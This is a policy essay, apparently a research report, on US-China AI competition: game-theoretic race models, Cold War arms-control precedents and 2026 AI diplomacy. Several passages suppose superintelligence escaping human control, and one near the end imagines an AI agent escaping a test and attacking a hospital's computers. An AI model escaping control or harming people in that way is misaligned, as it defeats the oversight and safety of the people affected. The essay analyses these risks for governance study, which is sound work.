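Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concerns about relative gains weaken quickly as the number of states grows. If A and B are the only two countries, A can stay level with B by refusing a deal that would benefit B more. If there are ten countries, A falls behind all those that make deals with each other. This is less reassuring about frontier models, where America and China are far ahead of everyone else, than about trade and technical standards, where many countries have a say.

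Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why a state would care whether a rival gained more than it did. He assumed that states care only about what they themselves end up with. A rival's larger gain can still hurt them if the rival turns it into military strength and attacks. Whether the rival would benefit from attacking depends on how much it would lose by fighting.

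Suppose B's larger gain from the same deal would give it a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and the winner would take all 26 units. Without the deal, the two countries are evenly matched, so neither gains by attacking.

| | Fighting costs each side 2 | Fighting costs each side 8 |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected result if it attacks | 0.7 × 26 − 2 = 16.2 | 0.7 × 26 − 8 = 10.2 |
| B's result if it keeps the peace | 14 | 14 |
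| What B does after the deal | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| A's expected result from the deal | 0.3 × 26 − 2 = 5.8 | 12 |
| A's best choice | Refuse and keep 10 | Accept |

B attacks if the losses from fighting are below 4.2. A wants the same thing in both columns, but it can risk an unequal deal only when those losses are high.

War between nuclear powers would normally do both sides so much harm that each can tolerate the other gaining more from trade. The argument for a decisive lead is in effect a claim that AI will let whoever is ahead use force with little harm to itself. Anyone who accepts that claim should worry about almost any exchange from which China gains more than America, but there is much less reason to worry for those who reject it. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case because they already harm the attacker far less than war would, so a country could use a lead in hacking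 against its rival even if nuclear deterrence held.

Governments could worry less about civilian exchanges if they could keep them separate from military ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes proposals for new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel", to distinguish the two. Separating them would be difficult because the same chips, and sometimes the same models, can help design both medicines and weapons.

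### What each side can gain without the other losing

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including the races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to spread it through the economy. A country could win one and lose another. Dividing the contest further, by the goods at stake, shows where the two countries' interests clash.

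| Good | Is one side's gain the other's loss? |
|---|---|
| Battlefield advantage | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Yes in the short run, less so over time |
| Talent | Partly |
| Market share | Yes for shares, no for income |
| Technical standards | Partly |
| Scientific results | Mostly no |
| Medical benefits | No, except for profits |
| Avoiding accidents | No, if the harm would cross borders |
| Preventing misuse by third parties | Mostly no |

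**Battlefield advantage** is zero-sum by definition, because when one army becomes stronger relative to another, the other becomes relatively weaker. But both countries can lose by seeking it. If each spends an extra $100 billion on drones and they end up evenly matched, both are poorer and may also be less safe. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race creates a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. Both countries also benefit if neither lets AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

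Advanced chips are scarce, and one that goes to a data centre in Shanghai can't also go to one in Virginia. But over several years, chip sales pay for new factories, which increase the supply. Neither country controls the whole supply chain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby points out that even America relies on Dutch lithography machines and on chip manufacturing in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. A country that controls a choke point, a part of the chain that others can't replace, can gain power by withholding supplies. But a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories would cut off supplies to both America and China.

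**Talent** is scarce in a similar way, since a researcher can't work full-time in both Beijing and San Francisco. But universities can train more researchers, and those who publish their work help people in both countries. When researchers move, they take their knowledge with them, but their former colleagues keep what they shared.

**Market share** is zero-sum, but revenue is not. A company with 60 percent of a $100 billion market earns $60 billion. If competition cuts its share to 50 percent but lower prices attract enough users to double the market to $200 billion, it earns $100 billion. Customers in both countries also gain from the lower prices.

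The US and China have both shared and conflicting interests in **technical standards**. Suppose each country gets 3 if everyone uses its own standard, 2 if everyone uses the rival's, and 1 if the two use incompatible ones. Both prefer any common standard to incompatible ones, but each wants its own. The conflict is sharper when a standard brings patent fees or reflects political values, as rules for facial recognition might. It is milder for standards such as a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. Amodei argues that compatible safety rules would be easier for companies to follow and would help regulators learn from each other, although he is referring to a coalition of democracies.

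**Scientific results** don't run out when more people use them. Researchers in Beijing can use a theorem proved in California, and Google could still use the transformer after OpenAI adopted it, though Google lost its head start. A discovery whose value depends on secrecy, such as a new way to break a rival's codes, can be zero-sum.

**Medical benefits** are not inherently zero-sum. A drug invented in Boston works in Shanghai, and curing patients in one city does not harm patients in the other. But companies compete for the patent and the profits, and governments can deliberately restrict access. Amodei's coalition would share AI's benefits among its members partly to make other countries want to join, which could turn access to medicine into a bargaining chip.

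**Avoiding accidents** is a shared interest only when both sides would be hurt. If AI in American hospitals prescribed the wrong doses, China would lose little, and a Chinese company with a safer product might win customers. If superintelligence escaped human control, it would hardly matter which country had built it. The two governments could still disagree about how likely such an escape is, and so about how much progress to give up to prevent it.

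**Preventing misuse by third parties** may be where the two countries' interests overlap most. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win decisively, worries that North Korea or terrorists could steal superintelligence and use it to make biological weapons. An engineered disease could spread through both countries. Amodei wants law enforcement and intelligence agencies to work together more closely against such threats, though mainly within his coalition.

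The US and China have less of a shared interest in stopping an attacker who targets only one of them. A government might tolerate criminals who rob only its rival's banks. Cooperation can also give away secrets, since an agency that warns its rival about a software flaw is also telling it how to attack anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw.

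## What do game-theoretic models say racing does to safety?

In most models, rivals in a race take fewer precautions than they would if they could agree on a common level of safety, even though a disaster would hurt them all. The danger depends on how bad it is to lose, how close the rivals are and whether each can see what the others are doing. Under some conditions, rivals slow down together without anyone forcing them to.

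### A race that the careless can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later papers start from. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

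Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how bad the team thinks it is to lose to a safe rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing, so it has to work out when the laggard would try to overtake it:

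1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard.
4. The laggard therefore accepts defeat if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 is three-tenths of the capability a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With that lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. Once enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

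If the teams are equally capable and have any enmity, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Both would be better off agreeing to take every precaution and letting chance decide the winner, since each would then have a 50 percent chance of success instead of none. This is true even at full enmity, so the game is not zero-sum.

However, the shared interest is fragile at full enmity (an enmity of 1), because a team that knows it will lose no longer cares whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster. At any lower enmity, even a team that is sure to lose wants the winner to be careful. The game would become zero-sum at an enmity of 2, when losing is as far below disaster as winning is above it. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

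Sharing the prize reduces the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI developers to share extremely large profits. Suppose the winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize. Losing is then worth a third as much as winning, even to teams that started at full enmity, so their enmity falls to two-thirds. With a lead of 0.3, the risk falls from 70 to 55 percent.

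More competitors usually increase the risk. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, all teams know one another's capabilities, and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a newer paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly finds in its model that an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of that pool into speed when more developers share it.

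### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ. When µ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | Enmity 1, µ = 1 | Enmity 1, µ = 2 |
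|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut them. Learning about a rival gives a team less reason to cut corners if the rival is far ahead or far behind, and more if the rival is close.

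*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The state with the better score is more likely to win, but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves its chances. If decisiveness is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning. If it is 60, a state with the same lead wins almost every time.

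More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to bring victory. When decisiveness is low, the race is safer if the states know each other's capabilities, since weak states see that taking risks is pointless, but when it is high, secrecy can be safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness exceeds about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. On this view, governments should be open about their capabilities at first and more guarded later. But nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, so it is hard to say when they should switch.

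### When can rivals slow down together?

In the models above, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which changes how information affects safety.

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and each company can develop AI faster, slower or at the same pace. If the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

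Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research.

If both companies race, each company's profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow by about 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. When the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 5 percent, the extra 5 percentage points of growth are worth the risk to the companies, and they can't sustain a slowdown.

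A leading company that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points of growth, half of the 20 percent it gets from its own progress. If the yearly risk is above 10 percent, slowing down is worth the lost growth even if the rival keeps racing, so a race at full speed is no longer stable. If the risk is between 5 and 10 percent, the companies face a stag hunt, in which both prefer to slow down but neither wants to do it alone. They may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.

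In this middle range, a company that can hide its newest model for long enough can build a lead before its rival reacts, so a joint slowdown works only if the companies learn about each other's progress quickly. More information lowers the risk because it exposes cheating, whereas in the one-time race a team uses information mainly to judge whether a gamble could win. A policymaker might therefore want companies to report whether they are keeping to an agreement but not exactly how close the race is, although the same data may reveal both.

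Whether companies stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that would both like to stop but fear that the other never will. In the model, neither ever stops and disaster is certain if trust is low enough, while two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high.

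Better monitoring can backfire in this second model. Each company wants to stop just after its rival, to keep a small lead. If it can see fairly quickly when the rival stops, it loses little by waiting, so both may wait. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping first is safe again, because the rival will see it and stop almost at once.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the potential catastrophe. An extreme case shows how this can happen. If a country is certain that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI anyway, and that this AI would be just as dangerous as its own, then by holding back it would lose the prize without becoming any safer, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

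In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, on the other hand, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, because only the most advanced AI creates it. Whether fear of disaster restrains a race thus depends on whether one side's caution makes a disaster less likely. An American company with a clear lead could probably reduce the risk by being cautious, but a company that two rivals are about to overtake might achieve little.

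### Can safety research or regulation backfire?

Safer technology can lead states to take more risks, just as seat belts may tempt some drivers to go faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. Suppose a state can deploy a modest version of an AI weapon with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a more powerful one with a 25 percent risk. It chooses the modest version. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15 percent. The state considers this acceptable and switches, so the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent. If the researchers had reduced the powerful version's risk to 3 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer.

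This can happen only if states are holding back because the technology is dangerous. If they are already using the riskiest version, making it safer reduces the danger. The warning is therefore most relevant to dangerous technologies that nobody has yet deployed.

Making racing less dangerous can also encourage it in the example with two companies. Suppose they are slowing down together because racing would carry a 12 percent yearly risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to 4 percent, the companies will race, and the risk they face will rise from zero to 4 percent a year. Research that instead lets careful developers move at 80 percent of full speed, up from half, makes caution more attractive because racing then offers less extra growth. A joint slowdown becomes possible whenever racing carries a yearly risk above 2 percent.

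The case for regulation also depends on the values assumed in the model. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues study developers who choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, and if it goes wrong, only the developer that chose it suffers.

A simplified version shows why the size of the risk matters. Two developers compete for a series of prizes. If both are careful, they win prizes worth 1 a year between them. Careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, but each of their projects may fail. A careful developer facing a careless one gets nothing. Ignoring the cost of precautions, the yearly payoff to each developer is:

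| Chance that a careless project fails | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival | Effect of requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Makes both worse off |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Makes both better off |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Reassures each about the other |

When carelessness carries a 20 percent risk of failure, speed is worth the failures, so a rule requiring care would only slow developers down. At 50 percent, developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by being careless but all would be better off if a rule made them careful. At 80 percent, they face a stag hunt, in which developers that trust each other are careful without a rule. These results assume that failures harm only the developers. If failures also harm the public, a rule may be worthwhile even at 20 percent.

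### Is a large lead safer than a close race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes disaster less likely. The leader always wins, and a rival that is further behind puts less pressure on it.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can deploy first, which makes it more dangerous. A laggard waits if it is weak or if enmity is moderate, and the danger then rises if it catches up. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, because it has little other chance of winning. If this laggard catches up, the danger falls, because better knowledge lets it compete more safely. So for bitter rivals, a moderate gap can be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large gap.

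Experiments offer some support for the idea that players who fall behind take more risks. In one game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, players move 1 step per round if they choose Safe, which costs money, and 1.5 steps if they choose Unsafe. Each Unsafe choice raises the risk of a setback, which happens only if the player wins. Players don't know in advance when the race will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a race between safe and unsafe development were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

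This suggests that position in a race affects people's choices, beyond their general taste for risk. But experimental subjects play for small stakes, and a government might behave differently if a mistake could kill its citizens.

A leader might also persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bargain in which countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. A laggard close to winning would presumably want a great deal in return for giving up.

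### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that this advantage would make the race too dangerous to be worth winning.

One danger is the temptation to strike first, which Aschenbrenner also expects. To China, a limited or covert attack on American data centres might seem less risky than permanent submission. America could avoid this danger in three ways, but each undermines the plan:

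- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no need to race either.
- America might keep its progress secret. But huge data centres and their use of electricity are hard to hide, and spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project.
- China might believe it could still win. But then the race would be close, and neither side could afford to stop for safety.

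Another danger is that the owner loses control of the AI. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage would also require the AI to improve very quickly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it.

The last danger is that the few people in control of such an AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones. As a result, America could lose its own democracy even if it won a race it had entered to defend democracy.

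These dangers don't always make restraint the best choice. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If America holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would end in loss of control or Chinese domination. If America considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because that carries the smaller risk.

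If an agreement to allow inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 percent, holding back would be the safer choice for America. Katzke and Futerman think inspection is feasible because training a superintelligence would require enormous data centres. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could train one on far fewer chips, or on chips spread across many places.

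An American race could also raise the probability that China races. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this one of their main objections to the view that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever their rival does. For example, if an American crash programme raised the chance of a Chinese one from 20 to 60 percent, it would create much of the threat meant to justify it.

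### Can a lead buy time for safety?

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a secure lead can give the leader time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner makes this argument for a two-year lead, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues supports it. At full enmity, doubling a lead from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 percent, and a lead of 1 removes the risk. If negotiations fail, the alternative to an American lead may be a close race, which is the most dangerous situation in that model. Someone who has no faith in a treaty could therefore support a lead for the sake of safety.

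Katzke and Futerman answer that a lead large enough to give America much extra time is also large enough to provoke an attack. Their argument holds only if China's leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive and would risk war with a nuclear power to stop it. Otherwise, America might keep its lead without being attacked.

But a leader with time to spare may not spend it on safety. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company with a small lead that has just reached the limit of what safety research allows. If it expects its rival to race whatever happens, it races on, because racing is worth slightly more to it than slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3448 versus 0.3396). If it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, it slows down. The prospect of later cooperation can therefore persuade a leader to use its lead for caution, so a lead and an agreement can work together. A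 government that feared disaster more than lost profits might slow down even if it expected its rival to race.

How a country gets its lead also matters. If American companies pull ahead by skipping safety tests, they give up the caution that the lead was supposed to allow. Preventing theft of their methods, or limiting China's supply of chips, could widen the gap without making American AI less safe. So the argument for a lead supports better security against theft, and perhaps export controls, much more than it supports deregulation.

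Even these measures may increase enmity if the rival sees them as hostile. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If controls doubled America's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.6 and the risk of disaster at 40 percent.

### What the models take for granted

**These models treat each side as one player.** American companies are also racing one another, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would work only if both governments could control their companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies two causes of haste besides the contest for the prize: impatience and disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others. These could make a company reckless even if it had no rivals.

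**The players know the payoffs.** Even in models where capabilities are secret, the players usually know how much each player dislikes losing and how precautions affect the risk. In reality, experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. In the earlier example, a company that put the yearly risk of disaster at 2 percent would want to race, while one that put it at 12 percent would want to slow down. Capabilities are also hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two states could each believe they were stronger and go to war.

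The models assume that one player wins and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But if AI methods keep leaking to rivals, coming second may be much less bad than this implies, and there may be no final winner. Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of a single winner and let both companies keep earning profits.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in their model, each state usually takes fewer precautions when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When one state minds disasters less than the other, the more careful state also cuts its precautions to keep up. They think a democracy would do this when racing an autocracy, because they assume autocracies care less about casualties.

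Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down, and they chose their scale for enmity without measuring how any real developer or government feels about losing. The 70 and 40 percent risks therefore help show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they don't estimate the danger of the actual US-China rivalry.

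## What does the record of past and present rivalries show about racing and cooperating?

Rivals often cooperate while they compete, but mostly on measures that don't require them to trust each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built up arms against some threats that didn't exist and overlooked a real one. They also set up a hotline, agreed on rules for their navies and shared an idea for locking nuclear weapons. The United States and China have agreed to set up a similar channel for AI, but so far they have agreed on little else in this area.

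### Two ways to misjudge a rival

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When a state buys weapons to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure what they are for and buys some too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wanted to attack.

Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), described two opposite errors that states make about rivals. They may treat a wary rival as an aggressor, which starts a spiral of arming, or treat an aggressor as merely wary, which invites it to take more. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, because concessions calm a frightened state but encourage a greedy one.

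The first error, starting a needless arms race, is tempting even to a government that thinks its rival is probably harmless. If the government thinks that trusting an aggressor would be nine times as bad as starting a needless arms race, arming is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is an aggressor exceeds 10 percent. Two wary governments that each put that chance at 15 percent will therefore both arm, although each is 85 percent sure that the other means no harm.

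In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis added that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons, such as fortresses, from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds holes in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's. Some researchers want to develop kinds of AI that favour defenders, but Rendall and colleagues note that more research is needed to learn whether this is possible.

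### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was mostly an error of the first kind. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. A year after the test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States already had dozens.

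Before the satellites, analysts had few photographs, so they estimated what Soviet factories could build rather than what they were building. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures than the Army and the Navy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. He was trying to hide weakness, and he helped persuade Americans that they were behind.

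By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union tried to make up for its inferiority, first by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then with a huge building programme. By 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles on land than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, but the American build-up gave it a strong reason to.

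### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The opposite error happened with biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning them, as did Britain, the Soviet Union and many others. The treaty had no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director before he moved to America, estimated that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people at its height.

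In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, about 20 years after the treaty was signed.

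Even in this case, the aggressor was not purely exploiting trust, since Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The deception was also less dangerous for America because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rival secretly kept going might have no comparable protection, at least if AI turned out to be decisive.

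People tend to dismiss warnings about China as exaggerated if they remember only the missile gap, or to see any agreement as a trap if they remember only the anthrax. In both cases, the mistake lasted as long as one side couldn't see what the other was doing. Satellites ended the mistake about missiles within about a year of their first pictures, but they were little help with anthrax because a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory from above.

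### How the superpowers cooperated

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to send, translate and decode. Khrushchev used Radio Moscow to announce his final decision to withdraw the missiles because a broadcast would arrive sooner. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, which opened that August. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, American leaders used it to tell Moscow what their warships in the Mediterranean were doing.

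The hotline was possible because both leaders had just been badly frightened and because they had to concede almost nothing. Neither had to give up a weapon or trust the other's word, since both could still doubt any message they received. Those conditions carry over to AI fairly well, except that the United States and China have not yet had an AI crisis to frighten them.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement barred captains from aiming guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at their bridges. It also required the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail.

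The agreement between the two navies worked largely because a captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, and the offended navy could respond in kind. Violations involving AI are harder to see. If an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers, the victim may not know for weeks that an AI did it, let alone whose it was. The navies also owned their ships, whereas private companies run most advanced AI, and a company might learn of an accident before its government does.

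American help with warhead locks is the closest precedent for sharing safety research. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. A Soviet weapon in the hands of a rogue officer could also have killed Americans. So in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks publicly at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

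McNaughton shared the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviets, but not the wiring details. The locks didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful, and the US didn't need to check whether the Soviets had installed them, because it was no worse off than before if they hadn't. Much AI safety research is different, because a method for making a model do what its owner wants also makes the model more useful.

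### Why AI is harder to verify

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to hide its own. Silos were suited to this kind of checking because they are large, take months to dig and have only one purpose. Limits on AI would be harder to check, because a model is a file that its owner can copy in hours and use to write either poetry or malicious code on the same chips. Satellites can find a big data centre, but they can't show what it is computing.

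In this respect AI looks more like germs than missiles. But training the most powerful models now takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work. Rendall and colleagues write that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips might therefore work for some years and then gradually fail.

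Verification also matters more for some promises than for others. A promise to warn a rival about an accident needs little checking, because breaking it leaves the rival roughly where it was before, while a promise to stop training more powerful models needs much more, because a country that cheats could gain a lead.

### What the United States and China had agreed by September 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides announced no agreement or date for another meeting. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

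The Lima statement asked little of either country, since neither was planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it was still worth having. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The US and Chinese governments held no second round of AI talks for two years, then took up the subject again at Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they were working on a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. The talks then planned for September would be the first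 US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi came to Washington later that week and, by China's account, told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

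Reports of what followed the summit seem to conflict, mainly because they were written on different dates. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments issued statements saying that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China confirmed the channel in its own statement, which makes the channel the firmest result of the year's diplomacy.

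How well a channel works depends on the people at each end. In mid-November public statements still did not say who would staff the US-China AI channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two countries already had a telephone link between their defence ministries in February 2023, when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The Pentagon asked for a call that day, and China's defence minister declined.

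If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and how to stop it. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Beijing would have more reason to believe it if Washington also handed over the agent's records, or if earlier warnings had proved honest.

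### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of that meeting differ more seriously. Nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

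China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It records no agreement on AI, only one to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, but described no safety mechanism.

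Bessent gave a stronger version on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes". Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises are very different, because a drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but probably not the second.

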